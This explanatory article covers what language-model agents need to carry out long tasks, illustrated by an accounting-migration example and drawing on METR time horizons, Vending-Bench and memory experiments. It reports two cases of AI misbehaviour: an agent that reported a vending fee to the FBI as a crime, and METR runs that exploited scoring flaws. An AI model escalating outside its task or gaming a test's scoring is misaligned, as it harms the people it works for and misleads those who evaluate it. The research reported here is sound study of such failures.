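# What language models need in order to work as agents: memory, planning, world models and grounding

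## What an agentic task asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a chat service, the continuation is the answer to a user's question. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have also connected these models to software that carries out commands, so that a model can edit files, operate a web browser or enter data in a business system. The model and this software together form an agent. In an agentic task, the model chooses actions, receives their results and acts again until it reaches the goal or gives up.

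A model that is good at answering questions is not necessarily good at carrying out tasks. It can explain in a chat how to clean up a list of suppliers and then, when given access to the list, leave it worse than before. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift from conversational to operational competence, and attributes operational competence to the model together with the software around it.

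Suppose a small firm is changing its accounting system. Its 400 or so supplier records are in three spreadsheets that different people have kept over the years, with duplicates, outdated bank details and more than one spelling of the same company. An agent has three days to move the records and related unpaid invoices into the new system, while the firm's bookkeeper keeps working in both the old and new systems.

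### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has learned a probability distribution that gives, for every possible next token $w_i$, the probability that it follows the tokens so far. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) writes this distribution as $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

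The model's weights and the contents of its context window determine the distribution. The weights are numbers set during training, and they normally do not change while the model is in use. The context window holds the text, tool output and images that the model can use to produce its next output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes a model as a function, $y = LM_m(c)$, from a context $c$ to an output $y$. The function keeps nothing between calls. A chat service seems to remember the start of a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

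*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training in order. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until it predicts existing text well. In chat training, the model first imitates example replies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. Here the reward is a score for how well people like the reply. Reasoning training, which drew wide attention with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, rewards answers that a program can check. Models trained this way write out a long chain of thought to work through the problem before answering. In both chat and reasoning training, the exercise usually ends with the reply, so the model never has to deal with the consequences. Agentic reinforcement learning, a newer stage, has the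 model act in an environment over many steps and rewards both progress and outcome.

The piece that turns any of these models into an agent is the harness: the software around a model that runs its actions, returns the results and decides what enters the context window. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the definition as a sum, language model plus harness. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a typical loop, which on the supplier task would run like this:

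1. The harness assembles the context: the goal, standing instructions, a description of each available command and the record of the work so far.
2. It calls the model, which writes either a command or a final message.
3. A final message ends the loop. If the output is a command, such as one to create a supplier record, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context. This may be a new page, a record number or an error.
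5. If the context has grown past a set size, the harness compacts it, replacing older material with a shorter version. Then it returns to step 1.

The model can act on the accounting system only by writing commands as text, which the harness may run, reject or send to a person for approval.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) identifies the indispensable parts of a harness by removing them. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without commands, it can't see or change anything outside its own text. Without some selection of context, old observations and outputs accumulate and compete for space in the context window. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the whole harness as context management, which aims to give the model everything useful at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. That definition is too narrow for the supplier task,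 since a harness can also restore yesterday's backup or block a deletion, and these act on the accounts themselves. Still, trouble on the second day is likely to start with the context the model is given.

### The situation in formal terms

An agent cannot see everything that matters to its task. The standard mathematical description of this is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which reveals only part of that state, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a new observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The description also includes a goal, which in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) is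 stated in ordinary language.

*Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, divides the state of the environment into the local machine, with its files and running programs, and the outside services the agent uses. In the supplier task, the spreadsheets are on the local machine and the accounting system is on the vendor's servers. The hidden part of the state also includes facts about the firm, such as whether the bookkeeper has added a supplier since this morning, whether two names belong to one company, and which of three bank accounts is still open. An observation is one page of the accounting system or a few rows of a spreadsheet. The goal is any state in which every supplier appears once, with correct details, and every unpaid invoice is assigned to the right supplier.

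Because the state is hidden, a well-designed agent holds a belief $b(s)$, a probability for each state that might be the true one. In *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) the agent stops when the goal states together have probability 1. Finishing the work and knowing that the work is finished are thus separate achievements. After each action and observation the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

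$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts where the action would lead from each state the agent thought possible. The factor $O$ corrects this prediction using the probability that the agent would see what it saw if $s'$ were the true state.

Suppose an agent presses "Save" on a new supplier and gets a time-out message. Using invented figures, suppose 90% of saves succeed, and the message appears after every failed save and 5% of successful ones. The probability that the record exists is then $0.9 \times 0.05 / (0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1)$, or about 31%. The agent could create a duplicate by saving again or leave the supplier out by moving on, so the sensible next action is to search for the record. The search gives the agent a better estimate of whether the record exists without changing the accounts.

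*Belief-State Engine* (2026) restates the classical result that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that has it needs nothing else from the history to choose well. A short, accurate note of the current state could therefore in principle replace days of transcript, while an inaccurate one misleads the agent at every later step until a new observation corrects it. Computing the best actions exactly is impractical for all but small problems, and language models do not normally write out the probabilities that make up a belief. The formalism describes what the task requires without specifying how a given agent meets that requirement.

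A chat reply is the same process cut down to one step. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues draw, the only state is the prompt, the only action is the reply, and then the episode ends. What training maximises changes accordingly:

$$J_{\text{chat}} = \mathbb{E}[r(a)] \qquad J_{\text{agent}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The left side is the expected score of one reply. The right side is the expected total reward over $T$ steps, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count somewhat less. Each state on the right depends on what the agent did before, so a bad action lowers the immediate reward and also changes the problem that remains. A longer chain of thought does not turn a single reply into an agentic task, because thinking adds text to the context but does not change the accounts. A long conversation falls between the two, because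 the other person reacts.

### Four features

The first requirement is memory. By the second afternoon the agent has entered perhaps 240 suppliers, the harness has compacted the context several times, and the agent still needs to know which records are done. Memory is the information from earlier work that the agent can still use, and persistent memory is the part that remains available after the context window has been cleared. The agent also needs state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date account of how things stand after a series of changes. If the bookkeeper deletes a supplier at noon, a list that was correct at eleven is now wrong, even if the agent has remembered it exactly.

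The new system has a button marked "Merge suppliers". Pressing it may move the second record's invoices to the first or discard them, may keep either set of bank details, and may or may not be reversible. To know the outcome before pressing it, the agent needs a world model, a representation from which it can predict the results of possible actions. In the formalism this is knowledge of $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, define the term similarly for agents and allow the representation to be inside or outside the model. They also point out that an agent can use something up irreversibly or close off an action that it needs later.

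Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where it leads before carrying it out. For example, the system accepts an invoice only for a supplier that already exists, so an agent that plans ahead would enter suppliers before invoices. This requires predicting the results of actions, and hence a world model. But an agent's getting the order right does not show that it planned, because it may have read the order on the help page or learned it from many such migrations in its training data.

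Suppose the screen lists "Harlow Print Ltd" and "Harlow Printing", and the spreadsheet row reads "Harlow". Grounding is the link between a model's words or commands and the particular things in the environment they refer to. An agent with a sound plan and a correct understanding of merging will still damage the accounts if its command targets the wrong entry.

Although these features are easy to define separately, they are hard to tell apart in a log. If an agent enters a supplier twice in the new system, it may have forgotten the first entry, misjudged what a time-out meant, or taken two spellings for two firms. Salman and colleagues note that errors also compound when later decisions rest on an earlier false estimate of the state.

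### Three places where a feature can come from

Each feature can come from the model's weights and architecture (the fixed design of the computation that uses the weights), from the context window, or from the harness. The supplier task includes examples of all of these.

| Feature | Weights and architecture | Context window | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | General knowledge of accounting, nothing about this firm | The list of finished records, while it remains in view | A progress file that the software reloads every morning |
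| World model | Expectations about "merge" from manuals seen in training | This system's help page, which the agent reads before it clicks | A test copy of the accounts in which to try the merge |
| Planning | A trained habit of working out the order of steps first | A written plan that stays in view | A rule that holds back invoices until all suppliers are in |
| Grounding | Skill at reading screenshots | Tax numbers beside both names | Commands that accept only a supplier's ID number |

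The columns depend on one another. A progress file helps only if its contents reach the context window and the model's weights enable it to use them. Guo and colleagues find the same many-to-many pattern when they map an agent's functions onto parts of the harness. Perception, for instance, depends on both the interface that captures a page and the component that selects which parts of the page the model receives.

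Much of the usual vocabulary for these arrangements comes from CoALA, a framework that Sumers and colleagues published in 2023. It borrows from cognitive architectures, older programs that imitated the organisation of human thought. Working memory holds the material for the current decision and persists from one model call to the next. Long-term memory is episodic (what happened on Monday), semantic (Harlow Printing changed its bank in May) or procedural (how to do things). Procedural memory is partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. Internal actions read from memory, reason over it or write to it, while external actions affect the world. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, may evaluate several, selects one and executes it. In CoALA, "grounding" means any external action, which is broader than the sense given above.

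The framework also distinguishes an agent from its environment by who controls a component and how closely it is coupled to the rest of the agent. A progress file that only the agent writes to counts as its memory. The accounting system is part of the environment because the bookkeeper can change it at any time, so the agent has to recheck it.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that such additions make a normal agent. They list four properties of language models that carry over to anything built on them. Models are stateless, as the function $LM_m(c)$ implies. They are stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs. They are sensitive to wording, so small changes in the context can lead to large differences in behaviour. They also deal with the world only through tokens, which may lose information. Perrier and Bennett argue that feeding the history back in does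 not remove the statelessness, because the apparent continuity then depends on how someone has selected and summarised that history.

The paper, from February 2025, makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often these properties do harm. In both this paper and CoALA, the model keeps nothing between calls. CoALA attributes memory to the agent as a whole, which Perrier and Bennett regard as shaky. Their practical warning applies to the supplier task either way. If Monday's summary reads "suppliers mostly done" instead of "240 of 400 done, H to Z open", Tuesday's agent starts from a different belief. One successful run is also weak evidence that the next will succeed.

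### Absent, unused or supplied from outside

An agent's failure seldom shows by itself that the model lacks an ability. Yet lists of what language models lack are common, and one forum post, *What LLMs lack*, treats planning, memory, learning while solving a problem and a general ability to get things done all as shortcomings of the model. Suppose an agent merges the two Harlow accounts and loses an invoice history. The model may have been unable to foresee the loss under any instructions. Or it might have answered correctly if someone had asked, "Can this merge be undone?", but merged the accounts without considering the question. Success is also ambiguous, since an agent may merge accounts safely only because its harness backs them up before every merge.

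The reader has to determine whether a model lacks each of the four features, has it but doesn't use it, or gets it from something outside the model, because the remedies differ. Better instructions can bring out an unused ability, but a missing one requires training or outside support, and support from a harness disappears when the firm changes its software.

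## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that can move one supplier correctly may still fail to move 400. Before asking which ability failed, a tester should measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and compare that with the fall that small, independent errors alone would produce.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that this probability never changes, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can complete at that rate:

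$$p^n = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with $p = 0.99$ has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with $p = 0.999$ has an even chance of completing 693. The two would score almost the same on a short test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete. If each supplier takes eight steps, the whole migration takes 3,200, and the agent needs an error rate of about one in 4,600 steps to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

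The formula also gives a prediction that can be tested without knowing $p$. If errors simply compound, the number of steps any agent can complete with 80% success should be about a third of the number it can complete with 50% success ($\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$).

### METR's time horizons

Steps are awkward to count in real work, since one command may create a single record and the next may rewrite a whole file. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

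1. Contractors with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times serves as the length. For some, METR has to rely on estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task in six independent runs. METR then looks for runs that earned their score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^{\beta})$, where $t$ is the task's length in human time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines.
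4. The 50% time horizon is the length $h$ at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon is therefore a statement about difficulty. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were 17% to 25% as long as 50% horizons. The gap later widened. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The first is about 9% of the second, whereas compounding predicts 32%. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so their ratio measures how gently the curve slopes, and a few failures on short tasks can change it substantially.

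### Half-lives and mixed difficulty

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the compounding model to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. It proposes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it has not yet failed, its chance of failing in the next minute is always the same. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, as a radioactive substance decays over time, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. The 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a half-life of five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

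When Ord wrote, the best model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. He considered that ratio of 25% close enough to 32%, given the noise. His exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's and had one adjustable number instead of two, although he ran no formal comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes. People behaved differently. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave less than 1%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours are eight half-lives.)

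A ratio of 9% is much harder to reconcile with a single half-life, but it doesn't refute the idea that each task has one. Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The overall success rate is the average of the two:

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, 2^{-t/10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, 2^{-t/1}$$

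This success rate falls to 80% at about 38 minutes and to 50% at 2.6 hours, so the ratio of the two times is roughly 25%. The hard tasks pull the rate below 80% early, and the easy ones then keep it above 50% for longer. If the half-lives are 100 hours and one hour, the ratio drops to about 15%. METR's data contain a similar mixture of easy and hard tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

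Ord mentioned mixed difficulty in a footnote in 2025. By 2026 he had abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve cannot establish this. For curves of the shape METR fits, a ratio below 25% is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve in all three cases.

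Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of one length, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are all equally hard, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of them and never solves the others. Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes, and found no model in METR's data for which it clearly falls. For five frontier models on the original suite, the estimates suggested that the hazard rises over at least part of a task. On the enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These estimates assume that runs are independent and that the start of a long task behaves like a short task, which cannot be verified from the data.

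The supplier firm can run the same batch of records several times to see whether the agent's failures recur. If the agent fails on the same ten suppliers in every run, the cause is probably visible in their records. If it fails on different suppliers each time, the compounding formula gives a fair estimate of how it will do on a longer list.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a similar check outside benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If a single half-life applied, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models, so the average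 success rate at a given length is a poor guide to how agents will do on a firm's own task.

### Why the longest readings are unreliable

An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the results were generally within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). On the enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to METR data reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

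Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few long tasks remain to show where such a model begins to fail.

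METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

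The human completion times used to measure task length are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in these times as large as the usual spread between testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation tried. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

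METR's task suite also differs from the ordinary work a buyer would want done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's figures that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours looks low beside METR's horizons of 12 hours or more, though OpenAI used its own tasks and scoring. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

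We also can't place the supplier task on METR's scale by its three-day length alone. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of the migration is this kind of repetition. The duplicates, which may be hundreds of rows apart, and the bookkeeper's changes link the separate pieces of work.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

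A model can fail at a task that repeats the same step many times, even when each step is easy. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one or more words, and it has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model is given the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the words for each turn, so it only has to carry out the plan.

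With one word per turn and no chain of thought, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required. Accuracy on individual turns also declined during a run, whereas the formula treats $p$ as constant.

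The decline might have come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, which is an effect of length. It fell further with each increase in the share of errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but inserted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to training models to produce the most likely continuation, since a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

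Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in the models tested. Qwen3 models that write a chain of thought before each answer kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct results rather than likely continuations. Their earlier reasoning is also removed from the context, which may help them approach each turn afresh. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

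A second test measured the most words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even large models managed no more than about six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If an error were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

The results are from September 2025, and all the models tested have successors. Adding numbers is also easier to sustain than office work, where many actions are possible and more than one plan may be right. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, but they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one on web shopping. A tester can check for it in the supplier task by stopping a run that has gone wrong, correcting both the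 accounts and the record of earlier steps, and letting the agent continue. If its accuracy recovers, the earlier errors it could see probably contributed to the failure.

### Months of running a vending machine

The dictionary experiment gives no credit for repairing a mistake, although many mistakes in a business are easy to repair. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with \$500, paid \$2 a day, ordered goods by email, stocked the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The harness showed the model the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and provided tools for taking notes.

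Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of \$2,218, compared with \$844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at \$476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because of the same small error. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had already arrived. It got an error when it tried to stock the machine, because the goods came later in the day, and it didn't wait for them as a person would have. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the \$2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary sentences, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages.

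The initial mistake in these runs was in tracking state, and it was harmless as long as the agent could still check its stock. The agent's next actions caused the lasting damage, so these runs do not fit the idea that an error is fatal in itself. A few agents recovered, including one using Gemini 2.0 Flash that noticed the date on an old delivery email and began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson then checked whether the breakdowns coincided with a full context window by comparing, for each model, the average day sales stopped with the average day the history reached its 30,000-token limit. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after reaching the limit, and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000. A growing context is therefore a poor explanation of the failures.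 Forgetting is harder to rule out, because older messages drop out once the window is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after that point. Nine averages of five runs each are too little data to determine how much the lost messages mattered.

Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, later extended the test. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine. The final balance in these tests reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that run vending businesses, addresses this weakness with tasks that connect each part of the work to particular sites, so testers can see where performance slips and how it changes over time.

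### Diagnosis by substitution

Another way to find the cause is to give the agent one correct input at a time and see which one restores success. Sinha and colleagues did this by supplying the plan and the knowledge, and again by replacing a faulty history with an error-free one.

For the supplier task, the tester prepares a copy of the accounts with 40 suppliers and a script that makes the bookkeeper's changes identically in each run. A run succeeds if every supplier appears exactly once in the new system, with correct details. The agent does 20 runs without help and 20 with each kind of help. All the results below are invented.

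| Gift | What the agent receives | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The normal task | 6 |
| Memory | A true list of what it has done and decided so far | 7 |
| State | A fresh, correct summary of both systems before each action | 15 |
| Plan | The right order of steps, from someone who knows the system | 6 |
| Target | The ID number of the record that each step concerns | 9 |
| All four | Everything above | 19 |

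Giving the agent the correct state raises success from 30% to 75%, far more than chance would normally produce in 20 runs, so the agent seems to be acting on outdated information about the accounts. The three extra successes when it is given the target could easily be luck, and the tester would need more runs before drawing any conclusion. To test the agent's world model, the tester can also give it a true forecast of what each command will do.

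A gift can also help by shortening the task. Suppose the agent normally spends three of its eight steps per supplier looking things up, and the summary makes those three steps unnecessary, cutting the task from 320 steps to 200. By the compounding formula, that alone would raise success from 30% to $0.30^{200/320}$, or 47%, even if the agent tracked state no worse than it did everything else. As a control, the tester can run the normal task with 25 suppliers, which also takes 200 steps. Only improvement beyond the success rate on that control is evidence about state tracking.

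Abilities also interact. An agent that loses track of finished records and also confuses the two Harlow companies will fail if it receives only the list or only the ID numbers, so each aid looks useless alone even though the agent needs both. It also helps to start with all four aids and withdraw one at a time. If success drops from 19 runs to 10 without the ID numbers, grounding matters, even though the numbers helped little on their own.

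If an agent does better when given a correct summary, something was missing from the run, but the model might have been able to supply it on its own. To find out, the tester should add a condition that replaces the summary with one extra instruction, such as to search both systems before every save. If the agent then does as well as it did with the summary, it could track the state all along but had not been checking.

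## Testing memory across steps and sessions

The substitution test, which gives an agent a true list of its past work, shows whether a better memory would help but not how the agent's own memory failed. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent asks the bookkeeper for the second time whether the two Harlow companies are the same firm. The agent may never have written down the answer she gave on Monday, the harness may not have retrieved the note, or the agent may have received the note and ignored it. To tell which happened, a tester has to know the ways information from Monday can reach the model on Wednesday.

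### How earlier work reaches the model

Within the context window, a model draws on earlier text through attention. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token $j$ a score $z_j$ for how relevant it seems, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{z_k}}$$

The model then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. Suppose one token holds the detail the model needs, and its score is 7 points above the others, which all have the same score. With 1,000 other tokens in the window, that token gets about 52% of the weight. With 100,000, it gets about 1%. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and can learn to score the right token much higher, so their recall may fall more slowly.

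The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* attributes "context rot", the common name for the loss of recall in long contexts, to the number of pairs of tokens, which grows with the square of the context's length. That growth mainly explains why long contexts take so much computation to process. The more direct reason recall weakens is probably that tokens compete for a fixed total of attention weight. Either way, the text is still in the window, so the model may find it on another attempt.

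When the context window fills up, the simplest approach is to delete old command results, which Anthropic calls context editing. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that context editing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information. Adding a folder for notes raised the improvement to 39%, so the notes added only about 8% to what deletion alone achieved ($1.39/1.29 \approx 1.08$). An agent that needs a deleted page again has to reopen it, and it may not remember that the page exists.

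Compaction replaces old text with a summary. In *How we solved the agent memory problem*, Svale reports from building agents at his software company, Sanity, that even one summary drops useful details. After three or four rounds, the agent knows roughly what happened but lacks the specifics it needs to continue. He gives no measurements, but we would expect this pattern from repeated loss. If each round has a 90% chance of preserving any given detail, only about two thirds of the details survive four rounds. Sanity instead condenses related stretches of history separately, keeping a sentence or two about what happened and a list of the facts established.

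Retrieval avoids this loss by keeping the original material in a store outside the window. The harness searches the store and adds the matches to the context. The store can hold far more than the window, but the agent gets only the parts that the search returns. A search for Harlow's bank details might find Monday's account number and miss Tuesday's correction.

An agent can also write its own notes. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a folder that persists between conversations. Notes are shorter than logs and can include a conclusion that no single log entry contains. But the agent has to guess what will matter later, and a short note often leaves out the evidence for its conclusion. For example, an agent that later reads "Harlow Printing has closed" can't tell whether the bookkeeper said so or it inferred this itself from an empty invoice list.

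The newest mechanism, which Anthropic calls dreaming, revises the notes between sessions. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a background job reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory, leaving the original intact. The model's weights don't change. Dreaming can correct a note that contradicts the session logs, but it cannot detect a change that no session has recorded, such as a supplier switching banks overnight.

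Revision can also make notes worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote a memory of lessons, and small errors built up because each version started from the last. In one comparison, the usual method scored about 43. Forbidding changes to existing entries raised the score to 50, and hiding those entries as well while the model wrote new ones raised it to 70. Keeping the raw records did better than all three methods. This is a reason to check each revision against the original logs, as dreaming does, and to keep the logs afterwards.

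### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic described experiments with several of these mechanisms on 6 November 2026. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) covers original transcripts, notes, organised collections such as wikis, and short texts that the harness supplies at the start of every session. Anthropic tested only its own models, and press accounts of the results differ slightly.

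*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents CL-Bench, which is designed to separate what a system learns during a test from what it could already do. One experiment used a database task from CL-Bench, and a Korean summary of Anthropic's work describes the procedure (PyTorchKR, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, 2026). The agent queries a database to answer a series of questions. After each answer, it receives the correct solution and may write notes. Each question starts a new session, and only the files in the notes folder carry over. The scores are average rewards.

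| Claude model | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 |
| Opus 5 | about 0.82 | 0.564 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the notes account for the difference. Opus 5 gained the most and almost caught up with its successor. But the conditions were favourable, because the questions concerned a database that the agent could get to know, and it received the correct solution every time. The supplier firm can't provide correct solutions, since nobody has a list of right answers for the migration.

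Comparing an agent that keeps notes with one that has no memory also doesn't show whether notes are better than keeping the earlier work in the context window. In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues found that this simple method beat dedicated memory systems. Agents often relied too heavily on what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Anthropic's models are newer, so its gains may reflect better judgment about what to write down, but any comparison should still include the simple method.

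Anthropic examined that judgment with the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports on two models after about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had written almost a million characters of text in 413 files and won one badge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, objects and game characters in separate files, many of which soon became outdated. It once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out its money and position because it could read them from the screen.

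The comparison doesn't show that shorter notes caused the better result. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model played once. The models also differ in much besides their notes. In an earlier public run, Sonnet 3.7 won three badges, although it spent nearly 80 hours in a single cave. Landymore reports in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* that the engineer behind that run said the model was poor at understanding the screen. Better vision could explain part of Fable 5's lead. Giving each model the other's notes would separate the effect of the notes from the model's skill at the game.

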